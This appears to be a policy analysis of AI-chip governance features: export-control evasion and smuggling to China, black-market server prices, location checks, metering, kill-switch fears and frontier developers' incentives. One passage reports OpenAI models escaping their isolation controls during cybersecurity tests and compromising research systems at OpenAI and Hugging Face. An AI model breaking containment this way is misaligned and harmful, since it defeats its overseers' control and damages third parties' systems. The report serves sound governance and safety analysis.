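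The first of these figures depends most on the assumed rate of detection. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had noticed about a quarter of all diversion, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. If the true rate is 10%, the total is 2.5 times what it would be at 25%. The second figure doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because it uses part of CNAS's method and the two figures are based on some of the same cases.

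The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, or 378,000 actual chips. The first figure is probably the source of the 450,000 "chips" that Tavenner cites.

Trade statistics provide evidence about smuggling that doesn't depend on counting dealers or allegations. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though two countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

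By Epoch AI's median estimate, buyers who evade export controls account for about a third of China's computing power but only about 3% of the world's. A chipmaker could lose all of these buyers with little effect on its sales.

### What a restricted server costs in China

Dealers in China can sell openly, so reporters have been able to ask them for prices. In 2025, DIGITIMES reported prices for servers with eight B200 chips. The later figures are for servers with eight of the newer B300 chips and come from three articles: The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, which carries a Reuters report; Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*; and Ferreira's (2026) *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

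| Date | Server | Price in China | US price | China price ÷ US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | $420,000–490,000 | $280,000–330,000 (implied) | 1.5 | DIGITIMES |
| Late 2025 | B300 | about $570,000 | $500,000 | 1.1 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | B300 | $1 million | $550,000 | 1.8 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | B300 | $1.1 million | $400,000 | 2.8 | Thubron |
| November 2026 | B300 | up to $3.4 million | $570,000–680,000 (implied) | 5–6 | Ferreira |

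The US prices for April and June conflict. At the April US price, the June ratio would be 2.

The November price is probably more than most buyers pay. 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, gives a similar quote of $3 million but also reports that a Shenzhen reseller said B300 servers had sold out. In April, such a server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month in China. At that rent, a buyer who paid 7 million yuan ($1 million) could recover the price in about three years, while a buyer who paid $3 million would need about nine. Rents have risen since, but 方 reports an increase of only about 10% after mid-November, when a new US rule restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad.

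These markups are what evaders pay to get around the export ban, and they have several parts. They don't measure what evaders pay to avoid a governance feature, because the server in Shenzhen and the one in the United States are the same product, and neither came with a compulsory location check or licence.

Scarcity is probably the largest influence on the markup that buyers in China pay for restricted chips. Servers built on the five-year-old A100 roughly tripled in price within months, to as much as $82,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Other supplies had dried up. When chips were easier to get, they could even be cheaper in China than in the United States. In 2024, Chinese data centres rented out servers with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, compared with $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When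 banned US chips are cheaper in China*.

Legal risk also raises the price, because dealers want compensation for the chance of losing a shipment or going to prison. But buyers should pay less for diverted machines, because Nvidia won't service them and many Chinese technology companies avoid owning Nvidia hardware for fear of US sanctions. Scarcity and risk are hard to separate in their effects on the price. The March prosecutions, for example, frightened dealers and reduced supply at the same time.

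Dealers keep part of the markup on smuggled chips as profit. In two deals on Epoch AI's list, servers worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million, and servers worth $180 million sold for $230 million. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in three reported cases, compared with the $55 million a year that BIS had for export enforcement.

### How a feature creates aversion

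A governance feature costs an evader money by making loss more likely. Suppose a restricted company wants a server worth *V*, and the chance of losing it is *p*₀ without the feature and *p*₁ with it. If the company would buy the server in either case, then

*aversion* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V*

If the server is worth $500,000 and the feature raises the chance of loss from 5% to 50%, the aversion is 0.45 × $500,000 = $225,000, or about $28,000 for each of the eight chips. These probabilities are hypothetical, and nobody has published good estimates of either one.

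A dealer's aversion can be much smaller, because a dealer can drop the scheme if it stops being profitable. At late-2025 prices, a dealer paid $500,000 for a B300 server and sold it for about $570,000. With a 5% chance of losing the server in transit, the expected profit was 0.95 × $570,000 − $500,000 = $41,500, before other costs. With a 50% chance, the dealer would expect to lose a lot of money and would give up. Avoiding the feature is therefore worth at most $41,500 to the dealer.

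By April 2026, the same calculation gives 0.95 × $1 million − $550,000 = $400,000. The black-market markup limits what a dealer could afford to pay to avoid the feature, though it isn't itself such a payment. Tighter export controls make chips scarcer in China, which raises the markup and gives dealers more reason to avoid governed chips.

The risk of fines and prison would make a dealer more averse to chips with governance features. CNAS thought that the documented cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of over $200 million. A $200 million penalty would be about $670,000 for each of the roughly 300 servers in the appliance maker's order, which is more than each server cost. But a dealer who expects to disappear before anyone can collect a fine will give it little weight.

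A developer caught hiding a training run would lose the run rather than the hardware. At $2 an hour for each chip, renting 10,000 chips for 90 days costs $43.2 million. If metering raised the chance of a regulator stopping the run at the very end from 5% to 50%, the developer would pay up to $19.4 million to avoid metered chips, or only about $1,900 a chip. It would pay far more if it expected the finished model to be worth billions.

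### When a weak feature leaves evaders where they are

An evader has no reason to avoid a feature that doesn't change its chance of loss. For example, a location check doesn't affect a developer that does its forbidden run in the data centre it declared. Even a check that raises the risk may not raise it enough to make avoiding governed chips worthwhile. In the earlier example of the Malaysian trading company, avoiding them cost $9,000 a chip, or $72,000 for a server of eight. A restricted company with a $500,000 server and the same cost of avoidance would switch only if the feature raised its chance of losing the server by more than 14.4 percentage points ($72,000 ÷ $500,000).

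Reaching that threshold depends on enforcement as much as on engineering. Suppose a location check flags 90% of diverted servers, officials follow up on 20% of the flags, and half of those investigations end with the evader losing the server. The added risk is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 9 percentage points, which makes the evader's aversion $45,000. This is below the threshold, so the evader stays on governed chips and accepts the risk, even though the check flags most diverted servers.

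If BIS had enough staff to follow up half of the flags, the added risk would be 22.5 percentage points and the aversion would be $112,500, so the same evader would leave. More money for enforcement could therefore drive evaders away from governed chips even if the chips didn't change. But if BIS spent some of that money pursuing dealers in ungoverned chips, the exit cost would rise too, which could keep evaders on governed chips.

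## Law-abiding buyers worried about confidentiality, sovereignty and remote disabling

Law-abiding buyers can also have reasons to avoid governed chips. Metering could reveal business secrets, governed chips could make a country more dependent on the United States, and someone could use a governance feature to switch the chips off.

Most of the people who have publicly voiced these worries work for governments, trade groups or research institutes. Few commercial buyers have done so, which makes it hard to tell how much they would pay to avoid a governance feature.

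### What usage data could reveal about a business

Even a meter that only counts operations can give away roughly how large a model is. Suppose a drug company trains a model on 500 chips for 30 days, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of full speed. The meter would record

500 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (30 × 86,400) ≈ 5.2 × 10²³ operations

As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers recommended about 20 tokens per weight. If the company follows that advice, *D* is 20*N*, the total is 120*N*², and *N* is about 66 billion. If it uses 100 tokens per weight instead, *N* is about 29 billion. A rival who saw the total and the dates of the readings would learn the model's rough size and when training began and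 ended.

For a company that rents out chips, the most sensitive reading may be utilisation, the share of time that the chips are busy. A competitor that knew the chips were idle half the time could undercut the company, and a lender that knew might ask for a higher interest rate. Sudden changes in load can also show when a big customer arrives or leaves.

Fleet Intelligence already sends utilisation readings to Nvidia, which also supplies the buyer's competitors. Nvidia says it runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud, DGX Cloud. Under a government metering scheme, officials or their contractors would receive usage data too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that any third party holding such data could leak it, and that the monitoring agency would become a target for attackers. Armed forces have the most to fear from a leak, because usage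 data could help an adversary judge what they are working on.

### Nvidia's demand for customer lists

Nvidia requires neoclouds to name their customers and state how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips, according to a report by The Information cited in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement.

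The customer lists can help with export control. Nvidia had already said it would not sell to customers that rent more than half of their GPU capacity to Chinese firms, and some sellers now refuse to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). But Nvidia can also learn from a list whom a neocloud serves and which of those customers are growing. Nvidia has disclosed potential purchasing commitments of up to $32 billion to neoclouds that it chooses to support. A neocloud outside that group may suspect that it is giving its customer list to a company that backs its rivals.

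Cloud companies seem to resent this kind of control. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* described a claim that Nvidia had told providers to lease its GPUs only to customers it approved. But demand for Nvidia's chips still exceeds supply, so a neocloud that refused to cooperate would probably lose its place in the queue, which makes it hard to leave Nvidia.

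A neocloud's tenants can leave more easily. When Nvidia announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement, *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) told German readers what data the tool collects and what tenants should clarify. If a bank renting chips in Frankfurt discovered that its provider now sends Nvidia readings the bank never agreed to share, it could move to a provider that doesn't use the tool, without buying any hardware.

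### Ways to reveal less

Confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Cloud companies already offer it to customers who don't want their provider to see their data. An auditor could use such an environment to test a model without copying its weights, and the developer wouldn't see the tests. But anyone who could monitor the power supply or the network would still know when the chips were busy. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the extra encryption may also slow some AI work too much, and the risk of a leak grows as the monitoring system can read more of the chip.

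In an aggregated report, a neocloud could tell a regulator how many operations all its chips performed in a month without naming any customer. This protects small customers better than large ones. If the average load falls from 9,000 busy chips to 5,000 in the month a well-known customer leaves, anyone who reads both months' reports can infer that the customer had been using about 4,000.

Cryptographic proofs could hide even the total. Each chip would seal its reading in a commitment, a string of digits that conceals the reading but stops the owner from changing it later. With some commitments, the owner can combine the sealed readings into a sealed total and prove that it is below a legal limit without disclosing it. The regulator learns that the owner kept to the limit and how many chips the proof covers. The proof doesn't guarantee that the readings were accurate, so the meter still has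 to resist tampering. Proving that an entire training run followed the declared code would take far more computation, because the proof would have to cover every step.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also raises the option of a chip that enforces a rule by itself and reports nothing, as a way to avoid leaks. But such a chip must be able to stop a customer's work, and might do so by mistake. A buyer who worries mainly about secrets might prefer this design, while one who worries about remote disabling would prefer a meter.

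The simplest way to protect most companies would be to exempt them. The same researchers suggest monitoring only large systems of high-performance chips, which most businesses can't afford. An ordinary company would then have little reason to avoid governed chips, unless it rented from a cloud provider that had to report on its customers.

### China and the H20

The best-known sovereignty dispute concerns the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The H20 has less computing power than Nvidia's best chips, but its fast memory makes it well suited to inference (running trained models). Biden administration officials estimated that losing the H20 would make inference on advanced models three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies. Companies such as Alibaba and Tencent could buy it lawfully when Washington allowed the exports.

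The US government effectively banned H20 sales to China in early 2025, then reversed this in July. On 15 July, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Some senior Chinese leaders found this insulting, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*. Within a week, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, cited security concerns and told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20s, Notebookcheck reported.

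On 31 July the regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20. It said that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and that American experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature (China Daily, 2025). An English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* contains the same points. The regulator relied on these American statements and did not claim to have found either function by examining an H20.

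Nvidia denied the allegation at once. A spokesperson said its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to Fortune (2025). The following week the company published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese.

Despite the denial, Chinese authorities sent companies notices in August discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work. The notices were not an outright ban, according to *China urges firms to avoid Nvidia H20 chips after Trump resumes sales* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf Times. In some of them, authorities asked companies why they had bought the H20 instead of a Chinese chip and whether they had found security problems in it.

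Nvidia told its Taiwanese manufacturer in late July to restart H20 production. It then ordered Samsung, Foxconn and Amkor to stop work on the chip, according to ICT Business' *China Warns Again on Security Issues Using Nvidia AI Chips*. The H20 brought in only about $50 million in the third quarter of Nvidia's financial year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said large orders never came because of geopolitical tensions and growing competition, TrendForce reported.

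The restrictions also spread to other chips. In September 2025, the Chinese regulator told companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that several had planned to buy in the tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Washington approved sales of the more powerful H200 in 2026, but Kress said the approved sales had produced no revenue and that she didn't know whether China would allow any imports, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*. The Daily Upside reported that China had once provided as much as 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

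Fear of tracking and shutdown may well explain why the first notices were strictest about government work. China has similarly restricted Tesla cars and iPhones at sensitive sites. But that fear doesn't explain why Chinese officials were already urging companies to choose domestic chips over the H20 in September 2024, eight months before Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. It also doesn't explain the rule that data centres must buy at least half of their AI chips from Chinese makers, or the Chinese planning agency's request that companies stop buying Nvidia chips altogether. These measures are meant to build up a domestic industry, and they would probably have continued even if Nvidia had proved that nobody could track or disable an H20.

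Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia hardware. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found over $3.2 billion of Chinese projects and equipment deals tied to restricted Nvidia processors. The total includes plans as well as finished installations. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the buyers included universities and ventures backed by local governments. Public bodies would not be specifying these chips if they feared a hidden switch enough to pay much to avoid it.

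The H20 episode is weak evidence of how much a buyer would pay to avoid location checks, because the chip had no active governance feature and Beijing made the decision for its companies. But it does show that a government can give companies another reason to avoid governed chips. A company like Alibaba might not mind a location check but would still have to consider Beijing's displeasure if it bought a chip that had one.

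### Dependence on the United States in Europe and the Gulf

American allies have also become warier of depending on US technology. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares AI chips with the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying the jet, partly because of its rising cost and concern about American control through its software. CSIS expects governance features to lead some governments in Asia, the Middle East and Europe to look for chips elsewhere.

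The US CLOUD Act of 2018 adds to the concern in Europe because it lets American authorities demand data from American companies, even data stored abroad. On 30 November 2026, Seyfferth's magazine, Dr. Web, reported in a headline that Secretary of State Marco Rubio was having US diplomats defend the law.

Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade group, argued in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a tracking mandate would deepen other countries' security concerns about American products, which he considered unfounded. He wrote that some countries were replacing American software with open-source alternatives, others had banned certain American products from government use, and some allies were telling US vendors not to bid for contracts. He singled out workload verification, because even a hint that companies might have to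 report customers' tasks to Washington could alarm friendly governments. He predicted that Chinese companies would advertise their products as "tracking-free".

Flynn's members would have to comply with a mandate, so they have an interest in defeating it, and his examples concern software and contracts, not chips. A government that wants to train large models also has few good alternatives to Nvidia, whereas a country that gives up the F-35 can buy a European fighter. European buyers may therefore strongly dislike governed chips and still buy them until a rival catches up with Nvidia.

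Evidence from the Gulf is weaker. In 2025, sovereign funds there made deals with American companies to build AI data centres, as Tech Policy Press noted. Gulf states evidently wanted American chips more than independence from American suppliers. But they made those deals before Nvidia required any location checks, and CSIS's warning about the Middle East is only a forecast.

### Whether tracking could lead to a kill switch

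Security critics of the Chip Security Act fear that a system for tracking chips would become a system for disabling them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, points out that the Senate bill's study of further mechanisms would cover ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center says chipmakers would, in effect, be installing a kill switch.

This goes too far, because the bill orders only a study at that stage, and an earlier version stated that nothing in it required a kill switch. But the Center has identified a real difficulty, since no manufacturer can know in advance which chips smugglers will obtain. A switch that worked on smuggled chips would therefore have to be in every chip of that model, including those in a German hospital.

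The Center also argues that hostile hackers could exploit the mechanism. American companies sell the same chips at home and abroad, so a flaw could expose the location of US military computers or let an attacker shut them down. Chips too old to receive security updates would remain vulnerable. Nvidia made a similar argument in 2025, comparing a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake.

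This risk is more serious for some features than others. An attacker can do little with a timing check, but one who found a flaw in an offline licence check might be able to disable every chip that used it.

Nvidia, CSIS and the Center all cite the Clipper chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency introduced it in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while giving the government a way to obtain the keys. The next year, the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. The Center incorrectly says the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. According to the Center, only one commercial phone ever contained the chip.

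Clipper is a good example of customers rejecting a governance feature, but those customers had more reason to do so than buyers of AI chips would have today. Clipper gave the government access to the content of conversations, whereas a location check reveals roughly where a machine is. Customers could also avoid Clipper by using free encryption software.

### Why a promise may not reassure buyers

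Terms can change after a buyer has paid. In August 2025, Nvidia defended optional software that the user controls. That December, Nvidia described its new monitoring service as opt-in and "customer managed". Less than a year later, it announced that the service would be compulsory for foreign neoclouds, so any that had relied on it staying optional were mistaken.

US policy can change faster. Washington banned the H20 and allowed it again within months. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. It took effect three days later, although data centres already over the limit have until February 2027 to comply. If Petrie is right that a firmware update could add offline licensing to an H100, owners can't be sure that even their existing chips will stay unchanged.

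Aversion then depends largely on how far the buyer trusts the US government. Suppose a state computing centre has 10,000 chips and expects that losing them in a crisis would cost it $1 billion. It puts the chance of this at 1% even without a governance feature, because the US government can already block spare parts and software updates. If it thinks the feature raises the chance to 2%, its aversion is 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million, or $1,000 a chip. If it thinks the chance rises to 11%, its aversion is $10,000 a chip, more than the $9,000 exit cost in the earlier example.

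*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that chips could reject any change to their governance features unless several countries had approved it, so the US could not change them alone. This could reassure a European ministry if its own government were one of those whose approval was needed. The US government would have to give up some control, and it has shown no sign of wanting to.

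### Buyers who accept or want a feature

Some operators want monitoring for their own purposes. The American neocloud Lambda and the data-centre company IREN used Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, before its general release. Lambda's chief scientific officer, Chuan Li, said that its alerts caught "both active failures and early warning signs". The quote comes from Nvidia's own announcement, so it is not neutral, but the benefit is plausible. If monitoring kept a chip rented at $2 an hour running for an extra 0.5% of the year, the operator would earn about $88 more. An operator that didn't mind Nvidia seeing its data could therefore prefer a chip with monitoring to one without. Even Flynn accepts that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify location.

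Export approval could be worth much more. Nvidia cut its list of approved Asian customers by more than half in July 2026, according to Constantin (2026, *Nvidia builds a white list*). The November rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, the reseller willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence to help win approval, told Martin that the rule affected even customers who had already passed background checks. He worried that it could end up "vilifying an entire region".

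The sums show why such a company would accept the tool. According to Faisal, a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November. If approval came 90 days sooner and the operator rented the chip out for the whole of that time, it would take in an extra

$7.19 × 24 × 90 ≈ $15,500

before electricity and other costs. The German insurer in the earlier example would have paid only $300 a chip to avoid the feature.

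Rudometkin sells chips, so his customers would bear most of the confidentiality risk. When Nvidia announced the requirement, it did not promise faster approval to companies that accept the tool. CSIS recommends a similar exchange, in which verification is voluntary and trusted firms that accept it get American technology on simpler terms. That would give many lawful buyers a reason to choose governed chips, but it would also appeal to dealers who plan to divert the chips and think they can evade the location check.

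## Frontier AI developers and the metering of their own training clusters

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose models. They are the most important buyers under a rule that limits dangerous training runs, though they matter little to a rule against smuggling chips into China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* counted only a handful of them in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each was spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more and typically training on over 100,000 H100s or similar chips. A bank or university with 500 chips has too few to break a rule on the largest runs.

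No US law yet caps the size of a training run. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international agreement under which states would prohibit training above a set number of operations, move all large clusters into monitored data centres and check one another's compliance. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt frontier development. Barnett would rather control training than the use of finished models, because a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train may need only a few to run.

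A developer can do risky work without intending to break any rule. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A regulator screening buyers for bad intent would have had no reason to stop OpenAI, which was running the tests to measure danger.

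### Reasons to accept metering

OpenAI already monitors its own workloads closely. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including output generated for training. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. An offline licence that stops a chip unless it is renewed works on a similar principle, but OpenAI controls its own system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes further safeguards that the company runs itself, from isolating models during research to monitoring them after release. A developer with such systems wouldn't need to build much more to comply with a simple meter, but would mainly be giving up control over who sees the records.

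In return for metering its training clusters, a developer could prove what its chips were doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that developers report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to check that the visible chips did the declared work and that the developer had no hidden chips. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development slowed.

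OpenAI has asked for rules that would need some proof of this kind. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A meter could help an auditor confirm that the run on the chips was the documented one. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

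Some of the hardware that metering needs would also protect model weights from theft. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) called for trusted computing on AI chips. Each chip would have its own cryptographic identity and prove that nobody had tampered with it, and the weights would stay encrypted until they reached an authorised chip. A meter could use the same identity to sign its readings. But OpenAI wanted to protect developers from outsiders, and a meter's readings have to be protected from the developer. Barnett points out that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could, and the developer's physical access to the chips would also help it tamper with a meter.

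Export approval is a weaker reason for American developers to accept metering. An American developer with a data centre in the Gulf could use the certification option in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) without metering anything. A foreign developer might have to offer more.

A frontier lab's best reason to accept metering is probably assurance about what its rivals are doing. OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wants all labs to show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed capability limits, and its October policy paper asked for government action to "facilitate monitoring and coordination" among labs. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies have gone further and signed an open letter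 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

These statements support shared rules in general but don't commit any company to metered chips. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the exact limits or how a lab would pass the checks. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* doubted that the frontier developers would easily agree on how to slow down together. If one large developer stayed out, the others would bear the burden of metering without the assurance that made it worthwhile.

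### Reasons to resist it

Developers have long treated the quantities a meter records as trade secrets. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition as well as safety. A detailed audit would require much more. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each developer to log the owner, chip type, time, code and datasets of every research job. The developer would then publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that don't make models more capable. Auditors, but not the public, would see the full log, and a leak could give a rival the results of years of work.

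OpenAI is secretive, but it has decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, changes over time. But OpenAI chose that measure itself, and perplexity reveals much less about how to build a model than code does.

Accurate records can also create liability. Dean and Larsen want developers to publish through a channel where false reports carry penalties, first in the safety frameworks that California requires and later in financial disclosures. An honest developer that misclassified a large project could then be penalized, and a victim's lawyers might demand the records after an accident. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from December 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests instead that developers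 that volunteer for certification should gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Some developers might want metering if it were part of that certification.

Developers also have good reason to expect limits to follow disclosure. Dean and Larsen present disclosure as the first step and a cut in research computing as the second. In their illustrative example, the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable falls from 66% to 20%, and most of the difference goes to serving customers. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year. The draft SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

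Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". A meter reading could rarely meet that standard, because a large training run isn't in itself an imminent danger.

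### What interruptions would cost

Interrupted training is the easiest objection to cost. Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 chips for 90 days and each chip costs $2 an hour. The computing for the run costs

100,000 × $2 × 24 × 90 = $432 million

A fault in the licensing system that stopped every chip for 10 hours would waste $2 million. If the meter slowed the chips by 1% throughout, the extra computing would cost about $4.3 million. For comparison, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. The last row of the table shows what 11 idle days would cost on the hypothetical cluster, although OpenAI may have used its chips for other work during the pause.

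| Event | Cost | Share of the run's cost | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-hour licence failure | $2 million | 0.5% | $20 |
| 1% slowdown for 90 days | $4.3 million | 1% | $43 |
| 11-day pause | $52.8 million | 12% | $528 |

These sums leave out the cost of finishing late. The 1% slowdown adds about 22 hours, which would cost another $18 million if each day of delay lost the developer $20 million in sales. The total would still be only about 5% of the cost of the run.

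Many small failures could be worse than one large one. In a typical large run, the chips work in step, so one stopped chip can hold up thousands of others until a spare replaces it. If every chip renewed its licence weekly, the cluster would need about 1.3 million renewals in 90 days. If one renewal in 10,000 failed and each failure stopped the run for an hour, the developer would lose 130 hours, or $26 million. Developers already deal with frequent faults. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. Quick recovery from licensing failures would therefore matter more than avoiding them altogether.

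None of this comes close to justifying a switch to other hardware. At the exit cost of $9,000 a chip used in earlier examples, replacing the cluster's chips with ungoverned ones would cost $900 million. The developer would lose that much only if the governed chips stood idle for 4,500 hours, or about six months.

The risk of later limits could cost a developer far more than faults. If a cap moved 46% of the cluster from research to other work, as in Dean and Larsen's example, the developer would lose 46,000 chips for research. A year of computing on those chips is worth about $806 million at $2 per chip-hour, though they would still earn something from customers. If the developer believed that accepting meters raised the chance of such a cap by 20 percentage points, its expected loss would be up to $161 million, or about $1,600 for each chip in the cluster. That is less than the exit cost,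 but it would justify a large lobbying budget.

### Chips that developers design themselves

A cluster of 100,000 H100s is hard to hide. With its servers and cooling, it draws roughly 140 megawatts, more than the average use of 100,000 American homes. Barnett suggests satellite images, power data and supply-chain records could help inspectors find such sites. But algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to the estimates he cites. Even at the lowest rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years.

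Some developers have their own chips, so they don't need to hide anything or buy from another supplier. Google trains its Gemini models on its tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon designs Trainium chips. Anthropic uses both alongside Nvidia's GPUs. Microsoft and Meta have also designed AI chips, and in 2025 OpenAI announced that it was developing one with the chip company Broadcom. Dean and Larsen's sample log lists TPUs and Trainium chips next to Nvidia's because leaving them out would misstate what a developer was doing.

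A rule that covered only merchant chips, which a chipmaker sells to other companies, would have this gap. Suppose a developer has 200,000 merchant chips and 100,000 equally fast chips of its own, and the rule limits research to 20% of the metered chips. The developer could use 40,000 merchant chips and all 100,000 of its own for research, or 47% of its computing power, and the metered chips would still show compliance.

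Switching from governed chips to its own TPUs could cost Google almost nothing, since its training software already runs on them. OpenAI would have to adapt its software to other chips and obtain enough of them. A rule that covered only chips sold on the open market would therefore favour developers that design their own, and would give other developers another reason to start designing chips.

Lawmakers could close much of the gap by defining covered chips by total processing performance (TPP), the measure US export rules use for computing power, and applying the duty when a company installs a chip as well as when it buys one. Barnett notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, so governments could count in-house chips as they leave the factory. Ball argues for regulating frontier companies instead of individual models, because models change quickly. A rule on companies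 could cover all of their chips, whoever designed them. Verifying the readings would still be harder. Google controls the design and firmware of its TPUs, so an independent body would have to check any meter Google built into them.

### Leaving through legislation

Frontier developers can also try to change the rule before it applies to them. Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint and cites Leading the Future, a political fund that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That sum is about a ninth of the hypothetical cost of replacing one cluster's chips, and a successful campaign would free every cluster in the industry from the rule. The fund's aims are much wider than chip metering, so its size indicates what companies and investors can afford, not what they would spend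 on this issue.

The developers haven't all lobbied in the same direction. Anthropic supports the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills. It left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) in September 2026 because the trade group was trying to keep all three out of the defence bill, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). ITI, whose members include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, said its membership agreed that the bills "undermine the American tech stack". This collective statement doesn't show how strongly OpenAI or Google holds that view. Anthropic's support for the Act doesn't show that it would accept metering, because the Act would not affect its American training clusters and would make it harder for Chinese rivals to get hardware.

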